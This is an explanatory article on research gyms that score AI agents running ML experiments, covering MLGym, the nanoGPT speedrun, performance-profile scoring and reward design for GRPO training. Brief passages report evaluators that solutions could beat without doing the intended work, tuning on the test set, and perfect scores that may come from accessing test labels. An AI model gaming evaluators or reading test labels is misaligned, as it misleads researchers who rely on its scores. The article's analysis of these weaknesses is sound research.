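# Research gyms that reward AI agents by experiment metrics

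## What a research gym is

A research gym is a computing environment in which an AI agent runs experiments on a machine-learning system and receives a score for the result. The environment supplies a task, working starter code, computing resources and a scoring program. The agent proposes a change, tests it and uses the score to decide what to try next. Researchers use these scores to compare models, and some have begun to use them to train models to do research.

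### One run

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 report from the AI company Prime Intellect, covers 153 runs by 18 language models. The task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training, so lower is better. Each training step is one update of the model's weights.

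The agent starts with the training script, a rulebook and a short instruction to reach the target loss in as few steps as possible and never to stop or ask for input. It has no internet access. The script already reaches the target in 3,290 steps. The agent edits it, for instance by keeping the learning rate high for longer, trains the small model on a machine with eight GPUs, and reads the loss. When a change looks good enough, the agent can claim a record. A command then trains the model eight times with the edited script, using random seeds that the agent cannot change, and a frozen checking program accepts the claim only if the average loss is below 3.27859. The margin under 3.28 cuts the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand. The agent then goes back to editing.

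Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the starting script's 3,290 steps to 3,010 in a day and to 2,726 in a run of more than eight days. The latest human claim was 2,600, so the model had closed 564 steps of the 690-step gap between the starting script and the best human work, or 81.7%.

Every research gym has the same parts, though the names vary. The *agent* is a language model that uses tools to edit code, run commands and read the results. The *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The 3,290-step script is the *baseline*, the working solution that the agent must beat. The frozen checking program is the *evaluator*, and the number it certifies, here the step count, is the *task metric*. One complete attempt by an agent is a *rollout*. A *reward* is the number that a search or training procedure is designed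 to raise. Someone has to decide how to compute it from the task metric. Step counts fall as agents improve, so a reward for this task might be the number of steps saved. Prime Intellect needed no reward because it only compared the models.

The scaffold can affect the result, but it is hard to tell by how much. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, reached 2,930 steps in one scaffold and 2,974 in another, a difference of 44. But two runs of the same model in the same scaffold differed by about 54 steps after a day.

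Such experiments are often called "recursive self-improvement", which can mislead because the agent usually works on some other system. In the notation of *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a research agent π works on a separate target system (*M*, *h*), where *M* is a model and *h* is the scaffold around it, and the score measures the target's performance. With $500 of computing services per benchmark, Claude Opus 5 raised its target's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 17.67% to 50.33%, while Opus 5 itself stayed the same. The paper leaves open whether the improved systems would do better research.

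### Reinforcement learning and the Gym interface

The word "gym" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent repeatedly takes an action in an environment and gets back an observation and a reward. The learning algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely and actions that led to low reward less likely, so the agent's total reward tends to rise. The agent has to find good actions by trying them, without being shown the right ones, so the method suits problems where people can measure a good outcome without knowing how to reach it.

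Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, gave a varied collection of such problems, from simulated robots to Atari games, one common interface. It rests on two calls. The first, `reset`, puts the environment into a starting state and returns the first observation. The second, `step`, takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a flag that marks whether the episode has ended. A research gym fits the same mould:

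| Element | Balancing a pole on a cart | Research gym |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Position and angle | File contents, program output, training logs |
| Action | A push to the left or right | An edit or a command |
| Reward | A point for each moment the pole stays up | A number computed from the task metric |
| End of episode | The pole falls, or time runs out | The agent submits, or its budget runs out |

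The two kinds of ending in the last row affect learning differently. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the maintained successor to Gym, splits the original flag into *termination*, where the episode ends because of the state it has reached, and *truncation*, where a time limit ends it. The paper gives the example of a racing car. If the episode terminates at the finish line, the car loses no reward by heading for a crash just beyond it. If a time limit truncates the episode there, the learning algorithm estimates the reward still to come, so the car learns to drive as though the race continued.

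Brockman and colleagues standardised the environment but left out the agent, so that users could build agents in any style. This lets one environment serve for both testing and training. A researcher can run ten models and compare their scores, or run one model thousands of times and pass the rewards to a learning algorithm, which updates the model between rounds. The environment's code is the same in both cases. Nathani, Madaan and colleagues (2025) applied the interface to AI research in *MLGym*, with shell commands as the actions.

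Research gyms are harder to run quickly than gyms for simple control tasks. A computer can simulate a falling pole in a fraction of a second, but one command in a research gym may start a training job that takes hours. Meng and colleagues let agents run several such jobs at once in the background, which reduces waiting but not the amount of computation. Reinforcement learning needs a great many rollouts, so the computation required is a much bigger problem for training an agent than for testing one.

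*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) defines a research task as *T* = (*q*, *d*, *C*, *V*), where *q* is a problem description, *d* is a dataset, *C* is starter code and *V* is an evaluation procedure that turns any submission into a single number. An agent may submit several times within its budget, and its result is its best score. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) adds the set of changes the agent may make, with everything else held fixed, and the gain *g*, which is the change in score relative to a reference system. Most disagreements about research gyms are about how large the set of permitted changes is or what *g* is worth.

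### Three uses of the same score

People most often use the score to rank agents, as Prime Intellect did. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) did the same with a harder kind of task in *ResearchGym*. They took five recent conference papers, kept the data, baselines and grading scripts, removed each paper's proposed method, and had agents try to beat the baselines. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 beat them in one of 15 runs. Such tests don't change an agent's weights, so the agent learns nothing lasting from them.

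Scores can also guide a search for better ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model propose research ideas in batches of 50 or 80 and built a system that turned each idea into code and ran it. They added the ideas that beat the baseline to the prompt for the next batch, then asked the model to combine their strengths in one part of the batch and propose entirely new ideas in another. Within ten rounds, this search cut the training time on a version of the nanoGPT task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The best human entry took 2.1 minutes. The improvement came from the growing record of what had worked, since the model's weights did not change here either.

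Notes can serve as that record. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gave four models three successive attempts at each of 120 research tasks, and each later attempt started with the code and notes from the previous one. In 84% of the tasks, at least one model improved after its first attempt.

The third use changes the model itself. Si and colleagues used the same experimental scores as rewards to fine-tune an open model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning, so that it would propose high-scoring ideas more often. Cai and colleagues generated 555 research tasks automatically and ran GPT-5 on them up to 256 times each. They kept about 17,000 of some 34,000 rollouts, chiefly by score, and trained smaller models to imitate them. This is not reinforcement learning, because the smaller models never receive a reward for their own attempts.

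A flaw in the metric does more damage in some of these uses than in others. In a ranking, it misplaces a model. In a search, it produces a bad recipe, which a person can still inspect and discard. In training, it shapes the weights, and the model may carry the habit of exploiting the flaw into other tasks.

Researchers have so far used most gyms mainly to rank models, although the name suggests training. Nathani and colleagues built MLGym for reinforcement learning, but their own experiments compare five models without training any of them.

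### Where research gyms came from

Software that experiments on machine-learning systems is older than language-model agents. In automated machine learning (AutoML), including its branch neural architecture search, a person first specifies which kinds of layers a network may have, how many, how wide they can be and how they can connect. An algorithm then trains networks with different combinations of these options and keeps those that score best. A research gym uses much the same loop, but an agent that edits source code can try anything that runs and that the rules allow, rather than only the options a person has listed.

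People disagree about how much this freedom has added. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports the reaction to autoresearch, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's system in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small model. Some critics saw it as little more than a rediscovery of AutoML. Karpathy replied that the older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from its previous experiments. Agents can write arbitrary code, as he says, but Prime Intellect found that the winning ingredients in its runs all resembled methods already in the literature.

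The direct ancestor of today's gyms is MLAgentBench, introduced in a 2023 workshop paper, *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*. The later conference version, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), set 13 tasks in which an agent could read and write files, execute code and inspect the output. The best agent, built on Claude 3 Opus, had an average success rate of 37.5%, ranging from 100% on well-established older datasets to 0% on some recent Kaggle challenges that may have been created after the model's training. Familiarity with the older datasets probably accounted for part of the success.

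Research gyms resemble two other kinds of test, data-science competitions and replication tests. In a data-science competition, such as the 75 Kaggle contests that make up *MLE-bench*, the agent has to produce the best predictions for a given dataset, but its method need not work elsewhere. In a replication test, the agent has to rebuild a published result. Zhao and colleagues, in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, call this skill necessary but not sufficient for an autonomous research agent. Nathani and colleagues use a six-level scale that puts replication at Level 0, improving on a baseline that is not the best known at Level 1, and creating a new method worthy of a top conference at Level 3. They place the tasks in their own gym, MLGym, at Level 1.

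### Two questions

How far research gyms can take an agent beyond Level 1 depends on two things:

1. How open are the tasks? An agent that may only adjust a learning rate is doing a small part of what a researcher does, even if it does that part very well.
2. Does the metric capture what research is worth? A higher score may come from chance or from a trick, and it may disappear on other data. Even a solid gain may add nothing to what the field already knows. Claude Fable 5 closed four-fifths of the gap to the human record, and neither it nor any other model in those runs produced a fundamentally new method.

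Narrowing a task makes its score easier to trust, because the agent has fewer ways to raise it without doing the work. But narrowing also removes the choices that make the work research.

Together they bear on whether AI research is a *verifiable domain*, a field in which a program can reliably check results. Formal mathematics is one, since software can check a proof line by line. If AI research is another, developers can train agents on it by reinforcement learning at whatever scale they can afford. That possibility matters a good deal to forecasts of automated AI research. Nathani and colleagues are fairly optimistic, calling machine-learning research a field of well-defined tasks with "formal criteria of verifiability", by which they mean benchmarks and tests.

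Attempts to build tasks in bulk have had more mixed results. Wang and colleagues screened 10,800 recent papers from many sciences for problems to turn into environments, and 2,117 qualified, about one in five. A paper needed a numerical objective, a measured baseline, a metric that a deterministic script can compute, room for improvement, a method that fits the computing budget, and a licence that allows redistribution. The last two requirements do not concern verifiability, so the share of checkable problems may well be higher. But passing the screen did not guarantee a sound evaluator. Of the environments they accepted from their main batch, 79% had failed some check and needed revision. In 37% of the repairs, the fault was that a solution could raise its score without doing the intended work. Garikaparthi and colleagues, who began with 1,387 papers and ended with five tasks, name reliable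 grading as the main bottleneck in adding more. For now, people have to make AI research verifiable one task at a time.

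## How MLGym works

MLGym shows in detail how people turn a piece of AI research into a task that a script can score. Researchers at Meta and four universities released it in February 2025 as a framework for building such tasks, along with a set of 13 finished tasks called MLGym-Bench. The models they tested are now old, but researchers still use the framework. Cai and colleagues, for instance, ran their generated tasks in it.

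### The container and the task file

Each run takes place in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. MLGym opens a command shell in the container, installs the software the task needs, and copies the data and starter code into a workspace. The agent works without administrator rights, so the operating system can block its access to particular files.

These permissions protect the evaluator. The agent may read the evaluation script to see how it computes the score, but it can't edit the script. If it tries, the editing tool returns a message explaining the refusal. Datasets stored on the machine are read-only too. For a dataset on Hugging Face, a public repository, the agent gets the address and an instruction to use that dataset. Nathani and colleagues expect an agent that uses different data to fail the evaluation or score badly.

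A short configuration file defines each task's description, datasets, starter code, evaluation script and time limit. The file also controls the read-only protection, so whoever writes a task has to remember to turn it on. They can make the task harder by supplying buggy starter code or none at all. A task can also have several datasets, which lets the evaluator check whether the agent's method works on more than one.

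The file also specifies what the agent must submit. The template that Cai and colleagues used lists four options: a table of predictions, a trained model with its settings, a language model that the evaluator runs on several GPUs, or Python code. Many older benchmarks accept only predictions, which would not work for a task such as training a game-playing program, because the evaluator has to run the trained programs and average their rewards.

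### Tools and limits

The default scaffold is adapted from SWE-agent, an earlier system for fixing software bugs. At each step the model writes a short comment and one command. It can use any ordinary shell command, plus tools for viewing, searching and editing files. The viewer shows 1,000 lines at a time, and the editor rejects changes that would leave a Python file with a syntax error.

An agent gets 50 steps. If it has not submitted by then, MLGym submits whatever is in the workspace. Each training command also has a time limit of 30 or 40 minutes, depending on the task. Without that limit, an agent could raise many scores by training a bigger model for longer.

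The scaffold shows the model only its five most recent commands and their results. An agent that finds good settings at step 12 may no longer see them by step 40, unless it saved them in a file. To address this, MLGym includes a memory tool that stores notes and retrieves the two most similar to a query. It also includes a tool for finding and reading research papers. Nathani and colleagues call both abilities crucial for beating the best published results, but their main experiments used neither tool.

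### Validate and submit

Two commands run the evaluation script. `validate` returns the current score, and the agent may call it as often as its step limit allows. `submit` records the score and ends the run.

MLGym's `validate` is misleadingly named because it returns the score on the test set. Machine-learning researchers normally tune a model on a validation set and keep a separate test set for one final check. With `validate`, an agent can tune its work against the same data used for its final score, which can inflate that score. The instructions suggest that agents build their own validation sets, but MLGym doesn't require it.

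Because of the two commands, each model has two results on each task. The *best attempt* is the highest score that any `validate` call returned in four runs. The *best submission* is the highest final score from those runs. The gap can be large. On CIFAR-10, an image-classification task, the best attempt by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had an accuracy of 0.840, but its best submission had 0.758. On image captioning, the best attempt by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.298, above the baseline of 0.279, but its best submission scored 0.125. An agent can lose a good solution by changing it and not restoring the earlier version, though some attempts may also have scored well by luck.

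### The 13 tasks

In six tasks, the agent tries to improve a model that learns from a dataset. The model classifies images in two of them, and in the other four it writes captions, predicts house prices, determines whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset) or predicts the next word. The next-word task starts from an earlier version of the nanoGPT speedrun code.

Three more tasks are reinforcement-learning problems, in which the agent must train a much smaller learner to play Breakout, drive a car up a steep hill or find its way through a maze. The starter code uses PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

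The last four tasks involve no training. In 3-SAT, a classic logic problem, the agent writes the rule a fixed solver uses to pick its next variable, and the metric is the time the solver takes on 100 problems. In the other three, the agent writes a strategy for a repeated game against a fixed opponent. The agent may read the opponent's code, so these three tasks mainly test whether it can understand a program and exploit its weaknesses.

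The table gives the baseline and the best attempt by any of the five models. The last column comes from *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), which lists a "human best" for 11 of the tasks.

| Task | Metric | Baseline | Best attempt, 2025 | Human best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy | 0.497 | 0.895 | 0.994 |
| Fashion MNIST images | Accuracy | 0.783 | 0.945 | 0.968 |
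| Image captions | BLEU (overlap with human captions) | 0.279 | 0.298 | – |
| House prices | R² (share of variation explained) | 0.880 | 0.931 | 0.990 |
| Sentence inference | Accuracy | 0.525 | 0.838 | 0.925 |
| Language modelling | Validation loss (lower is better) | 4.673 | 3.966 | 3.500 |
| Breakout | Score | 48.8 | 71.4 | 100 |
| Mountain Car | Reward | 33.8 | 96.3 | 99 |
| Meta Maze | Return | 15.7 | 48.6 | 52.5 |
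| Prisoner's Dilemma | Reward | 2.372 | 2.632 | 3.000 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Reward | 1.023 | 1.444 | 1.667 |
| Colonel Blotto | Reward | −0.248 | 0.576 | 0.500 |
| 3-SAT | Seconds (lower is better) | 16.2 | 13.7 | – |

At least one model beat the baseline on every task. Models can also score above the listed human-best figures, as Claude did on Colonel Blotto with 0.576 against 0.500.

### One task: CIFAR-10

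CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 10,000 reserved for testing. The starter script takes about 15 minutes to train a classifier that labels 49.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The agent starts in the task's folder, where it typically lists the files, reads the baseline script and starts editing. It then trains the new classifier, writes a predicted class for every test image to `submission.csv` and calls `validate`. Each training run may take at most 30 minutes. The agent's whole run averaged about four hours on one GPU, which is enough time for about eight full-length training runs.

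Meta's Llama 3.1 405B barely improved on the starter script, reaching an accuracy of 0.548 in its best attempt. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.733, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.840, OpenAI's o1-preview 0.857 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.895. Claude's classifier got about 1,050 of the 10,000 test images wrong, compared with about 5,030 for the starter script. That closed 80% of the accuracy gap between the starter script and the best human-built classifier, which scores 0.994. But the human-built classifier gets only about 60 images wrong, so Claude's made more than 17 times as many errors. The starter script was weak enough that an agent could improve it a great deal without coming near the state of the art.

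### Combining unlike scores

Nathani and colleagues compared models across MLGym's tasks using *performance profiles*, which Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré introduced in 2002 to compare optimisation software. The tasks are scored by different metrics, such as accuracy, loss or time in seconds, so if MLGym averaged the raw scores, tasks with large numbers such as Breakout would dominate. Averaging ranks would hide the size of the differences between models. For example, the top three models on Battle of the Sexes scored 1.444, 1.443 and 1.442.

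The calculation starts with a *performance ratio* for each agent on each task. Where higher scores are better,

*r* = (best score by any agent) / (this agent's score).

When lower scores are better, the fraction is inverted. In both cases, the best agent has a ratio of 1 and every other agent has a larger one. On CIFAR-10, Claude has the best score, 0.895, so GPT-4o's ratio is 0.895/0.733 = 1.22. The next step is to take the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, which is 0.087 for GPT-4o and 0 for Claude.

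An agent's *performance profile* is a curve that shows on what share of the tasks it comes close to the best score, for every possible meaning of "close":

ρ(τ) = (number of tasks with log₁₀ *r* ≤ τ) / (number of tasks).

At τ = 0.1, for example, a task counts if the agent's score is within a factor of 1.26 of the best score. GPT-4o meets this threshold on 9 of the 13 tasks, and o1-preview on 11. A better agent's curve rises at smaller values of τ.

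To get a single number, Nathani and colleagues take the area under this curve, the *AUP*:

AUP = ∫ ρ(τ) dτ, from τ = 1 to τ = τ_max,

where τ_max is the point by which every agent's curve has reached 100%.

The lower limit of 1 in this formula can't be right. The best agent on a task has a log-ratio of 0, so the curve starts at 0, and the largest log-ratio in the best-attempt results is 1.13. The area between 1 and 1.13 can't exceed 0.13, but the published AUPs lie between 1.000 and 1.176, which fits an integral from 0 to about 1.2. The lower limit probably comes from the version of the method without logarithms. Evaluma's software guide, *Performance Profiles*, describes that version, in which the curve starts at 1 because 1 is the best possible ratio.

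With the limits corrected, the AUP has a simple meaning. A task adds to the curve from the agent's log-ratio onwards, so it contributes 1.2 minus that log-ratio to the total before the division by 13. Hence

AUP = 1.2 − (the agent's average log-ratio).

For o1-preview the average log-ratio is 0.049, which gives 1.151. The published figure is 1.150. The formula also makes it possible to turn each AUP back into something easier to picture, the factor by which an agent typically fell short of the best score:

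| Model | AUP, best attempts | AUP, best submissions | Typical ratio, best attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.150 | 1.176 | 1.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.142 | 1.135 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.140 | 1.125 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.015 | 1.039 | 1.53 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.029 | 1.58 |

### Where the ratios break down

Ratios only make sense for positive scores with a meaningful zero. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide troops among several battlefields, and the baseline strategy has an average reward of −0.248. An agent that scored −0.1 would beat the baseline, but its ratio would be negative and so have no logarithm. A score of 0 would require dividing by zero.

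This didn't affect any of the five models, because their best scores on Blotto were all positive, but some were close to zero. Llama scored 0.043 against Claude's 0.576, a ratio of 13.4, and Blotto accounts for nearly half of Llama's total shortfall over all 13 tasks. The ratio depends on where the reward scale happens to start. If the game's designers had added 1 to every reward, the strategies would be no better or worse, but Llama's ratio would be 1.5. Blotto also decides second place on best attempts, where Claude is narrowly ahead of Gemini but would be clearly behind if the task were left out.

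If an agent produces no valid solution or doesn't beat the baseline, its ratio is set to 1.05 times the baseline's. This rule handles GPT-4o's −216 on Mountain Car, but it can be very lenient. On image captioning, o1-preview scored 0.135, less than half the baseline, but its penalty was only 0.05 because the baseline was close to the best score. GPT-4o received a larger penalty, 0.087, on CIFAR-10, even though its score of 0.733 was far above the baseline.

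An agent's AUP also depends on the other agents in the comparison, because every ratio is relative to the best score among them. Llama's AUP rises from 1.015 for best attempts to 1.039 for best submissions, although none of its scores is better in the second set and several are worse. It rises because Claude did not submit its best Blotto strategy, so the top score on that task fell from 0.576 to 0.247 and Llama's 0.041 was closer to it. The AUPs of GPT-4o and o1-preview rise in the same way.

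The difference between two agents' AUPs is safer to use than either AUP alone, because the best score cancels out in the subtraction. This leaves the average log-ratio of the two agents' own scores (or, where one of them failed, of the stand-in based on the baseline). A new rival can therefore move everyone's AUP up or down without changing their order, but that shift makes percentages meaningless. Nathani and colleagues write that Gemini achieved 99% of o1-preview's AUP, but by the same arithmetic GPT-4o, the weakest model, achieved 87%, because most of each score is the constant 1.2.

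AUPs from different papers are not comparable for the same reason. Cai and colleagues give an untrained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, an average AUP of 0.89 in one table and 1.02 in another. The task scores are the same in both tables, so the difference probably comes from the other agents in each comparison. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* avoids the problem by scaling scores against the fixed human-best values.

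### What the five models did

Counting each model's best of four attempts per task, the models beat the baseline in 56 of the 65 combinations of model and task. o1-preview did best overall but was also the most expensive. The paper says Gemini cost about a ninth as much, but the token counts and prices listed there imply closer to a twenty-fifth.

Nathani and colleagues conclude that the models usually improved on the baseline by finding better hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a person normally picks before training starts. They saw no new algorithms or architectures and no substantial improvements. This is their overall judgement, and they don't count which changes produced which gains. It also covers only agents with 50 steps, no access to papers and a short memory, and some of the tasks involved little besides tuning. For sentence inference, for example, the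 agents were told to find good hyperparameters and a good strategy for adjusting an existing model.

Many runs ended in errors. The MLGym paper examines 220 runs on 11 of the tasks and calls a run that ended in an error *failed* if it never produced a valid solution and *incomplete* if it produced at least one. About 75% of the errors that ended a run were evaluation errors, usually because the agent's submission was missing or in the wrong format. Gemini was the only model that never submitted anything invalid. GPT-4o failed most often. Claude also failed often, though its best scores were among the highest. The AUP does not reflect Claude's failures because it uses only the best of four runs.

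Language modelling and the three reinforcement-learning tasks had the most failures. These tasks have more complicated code and require harder decisions about architecture or algorithm. Every run on Fashion MNIST and Prisoner's Dilemma produced a valid solution.

Half of the agents' commands were edits, and only 1% were searches. Some agents submitted as early as step 5 of 50, too early to have tried much. Others hit the cost limit. This was the second most common error for Claude, Gemini and o1-preview, so a larger budget might have raised their scores.

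### Later scores

Later results on the same tasks are patchy and hard to compare. Cai and colleagues ran three open Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, three times on each task. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model produced a valid solution in 29 of 39 runs. It sometimes did about as well as the much larger models of 2025. For example, its valid runs on sentence inference averaged 0.835, against the earlier best of 0.838. But it failed all three runs on Fashion MNIST, which none of the 2025 models had trouble with.

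Some of the scores in that paper are implausibly high. After training on the generated tasks, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models each averaged 0.667 on CIFAR-10 with two valid runs out of three, so both valid runs scored 1.000. The human best is 0.994, and a small model under a 30-minute training limit is very unlikely to have beaten it. The agents may have accessed the test labels, or the evaluation may be faulty. The paper does not discuss these scores, and without an explanation they are poor evidence of progress on the task.

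Researchers have built newer suites for stronger models. *MLS-Bench* (2026), for example, compares Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and others with the human state of the art in 12 areas of machine learning.

### Six capability levels

In full, the six-level scale that Nathani and colleagues propose for AI research agents runs:

- **Level 0, reproduction.** The agent can reproduce a published paper, with or without the original code.
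- **Level 1, baseline improvement.** It can improve on code that is not state of the art.
- **Level 2, state of the art.** It can match the best known result from a task description and the earlier literature, without seeing the paper or code behind that result.
- **Level 3, novel contribution.** It can devise a new method that sets records on several benchmarks and deserves publication at a top conference.
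- **Level 4, groundbreaking contribution.** It can identify the key questions as well as the answers, in work that deserves an oral presentation or a best-paper award.
- **Level 5, long-term agenda.** It can choose its own questions and keep making discoveries for weeks, months or years, with breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel or Turing prize.

The MLGym paper puts MLGym-Bench at Level 1, and the CIFAR-10 task shows why. An agent can add 40 percentage points to the baseline's accuracy and still be well short of the best known result.

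The same framework could in principle test for Level 2, using tasks that withhold the best method from the agent, like those in ResearchGym. MLGym's paper-search tool would then need a cut-off date so that the agent couldn't look up the method, and the test would still be invalid for a model that had seen the method in training. The definitions of Level 3 and above depend on what a conference or a prize committee would accept, which an evaluation script can't compute.

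The paper's ethics section suggests that developers could use MLGym-Bench to measure autonomy under their safety frameworks, the policies by which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. It also states that a model able to solve a substantial part of the benchmark could probably carry out many open-ended AI research tasks. Success at Level 1 does not imply this, and the models of early 2025 could often beat the baseline on these 13 tasks by adjusting hyperparameters.

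## How an experiment's result becomes a reward

Developers have to choose a formula that turns an evaluator's measurements into rewards, and decide what reward to give an attempt that crashes without producing a measurement. In some set-ups, the reward for a crash influences training more than the quality of the ideas does.

### Common conversions

In these formulas *s* is the score, with its sign flipped if lower values are better, and *b* is the baseline's score.

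| Conversion | Reward |
|---|---|
| Raw score | *s* |
| Reciprocal of the loss *L* | 1/*L* |
| Gain over the baseline | *s* − *b* |
| Fraction of the gap closed | (*s* − *b*) / (*s*\* − *b*), where *s*\* is a reference solution's score |
| Rank | Share of the other runs in the group that score lower |
| Z-score | (*s* − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation |
| Keep or discard | 1 if *s* beats the current best by more than a margin δ, otherwise 0 |

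The **raw score** can serve as the reward without further design choices, as long as the run succeeds. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used it to train a small model on Kaggle contests, one contest at a time. When training mixes tasks with different metrics, the learning algorithm has to rescale the scores, as MLGym's comparisons do.

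The **reciprocal of the loss**, 1/*L*, is always positive and gives lower losses a higher reward. A failed run can naturally get 0, the value 1/*L* approaches as the loss grows without limit. But useful language models differ by only a few per cent in loss, so a good result gets almost the same reward as a mediocre one.

The **gain over the baseline** gives credit only for progress. It favours agents that start from a weak baseline, and it depends on the units used to measure the gain. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026), a study of how to pay people and agents who improve a shared solution, calculates what 91 successive records in the nanoGPT speedrun would have earned. The first ten records would have received 85% of the money at a fixed price per second saved, but 43% if equal percentage savings earned equal amounts. A reward per second saved therefore favours the easy savings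 available while the script is still slow.

The **fraction of the gap closed** between a baseline and a reference score puts different tasks on one scale. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) used it for seven research competitions, setting the baseline at 0 and the top human entry at 100%. The score has no lower limit, and a small gap between baseline and reference magnifies every difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −94.7% on machine unlearning, which means making a model forget particular training data. That one result put Claude last of five models, with an average of −5.2%. Over the other six tasks it averaged 9.7%, almost level with the overall winner, Gemini, at 9.9%.

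For training, developers can cut such values off at 0 and 1, but they must still choose the two ends of the scale. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a project to train a model for machine-learning engineering, found that limits from public leaderboards were often so wide that the agent's programs all landed in a narrow band, and clearly different programs earned nearly equal rewards. The project instead set the top of the scale at the best score seen so far and the bottom somewhat below the sixteenth-best. The scale moves up as the agent improves, so a program that earned a high reward early in training may earn little later.

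A reward based on **rank** depends only on the order of the scores. This protects training from extreme scores, since a disastrous run is treated like any other last-place run, but it also means that a breakthrough gets the same reward as a narrow win.

The **z-score** keeps the size of the lead but still depends on the other runs. Cai and colleagues used it to pick which GPT-5 rollouts to train on. On 123 of their 555 tasks, GPT-5 produced valid solutions but never beat the baseline. The best of those attempts could still have a high z-score, so a second filter kept only runs that beat the baseline.

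**Keep or discard** is the rule in Karpathy's autoresearch, where the agent keeps an edit only if the score improves. The rule is simple and preserves every recorded gain, but it is sensitive to the margin, meaning how much improvement it requires. With no margin and one noisy run on each side, a change that does nothing has an even chance of acceptance. Zanolini and Le tested such a change by renaming a variable, and their check accepted it 8 times in 20. A large margin keeps out such changes but also rejects small real gains. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop whose rule was too loose. Revising a question-answering system that already scored 0.88, the loop accepted five changes in a row. Some were real improvements, but the last two were accepted by chance and left the system only 0.01 above its starting score.

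### Eight runs, one crash

A language-model training task shows how much the conversion can matter. The agent proposes a change to a nanoGPT training script, the script runs for 25 minutes, and the reward is 1/*L*, or 0 if the run crashes. The numbers come from an experiment by Si and colleagues:

- The baseline's loss of 3.255 earns 0.307.
- The best loss found, 3.141, earns 0.318.
- A crash earns 0.

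Going from a crash to the baseline raises the reward by 0.307, about 27 times the 0.011 gained by going from the baseline to the best known result. A model that picked each next token at random would have a loss of about 10.8 and a reward of 0.09, so a crash is rewarded less than a model that has learned nothing.

The next step is to turn rewards into changes to the model. A common method is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt *N* times, and the evaluator gives each answer a reward *r*. GRPO then computes each answer's *advantage*:

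*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the *N* rewards. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, with a stronger push for larger advantages. Two further terms limit how far the model can move in one update and how far it can drift from its starting point. Older methods train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, but GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

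Take a group of eight ideas. Six match the baseline, one matches the best known result, and one crashes. The mean reward is 0.270 and the standard deviation is 0.102, so the advantages are:

| Run | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary ideas | 0.307 | 0.36 each |
| Best idea | 0.318 | 0.47 |
| Crash | 0 | −2.64 |

The best idea gets only slightly more reinforcement than an idea that achieved nothing, and the six ordinary ideas together get more than four times as much as the best one. By far the strongest effect of training is to teach the agent to avoid whatever crashed, and the safest way to do that is to propose something simple.

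If the eighth run had finished and also matched the baseline, the best idea's advantage would rise to 2.65, even though its own result is the same, and the other seven would get −0.38 each. Training would then make the model more likely to produce the best idea and less likely to produce the ordinary ones.

More crashes make the problem worse. In a large group where half the runs crash, an ordinary idea gets an advantage of about 1.00 and the best idea about 1.07. Crash rates like that are realistic. When Si and colleagues had GPT-5 write the code for several models' ideas, 42% to 78% of the ideas ran successfully.

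### Choosing what a crash costs

Simply rescaling the rewards does not help. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. What counts is how far the crash lies from the other runs, compared with how far those runs lie from each other:

| Reward for the crash | Ordinary ideas | Best idea | Crash |
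|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.47 | −2.64 |
| 0.296 (as far below the baseline as the best is above it) | 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.307 (equal to the baseline) | −0.38 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

With the last row, the agent has no reason to prefer working code to broken code. The middle row looks like a sensible compromise, but to set it, the developers need a rough idea of how large a good improvement will be.

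Another weakness of an all-or-nothing penalty is that it gives every failed program the same reward, however close it came to working. When all the rewards in a group are the same, their standard deviation is 0, and standard versions of GRPO set every advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. A weak agent whose programs all crash therefore learns nothing. If some programs succeed, the failures all get the same negative advantage, a problem that *Learning from Failures* (2026) describes for tasks with right and wrong answers.

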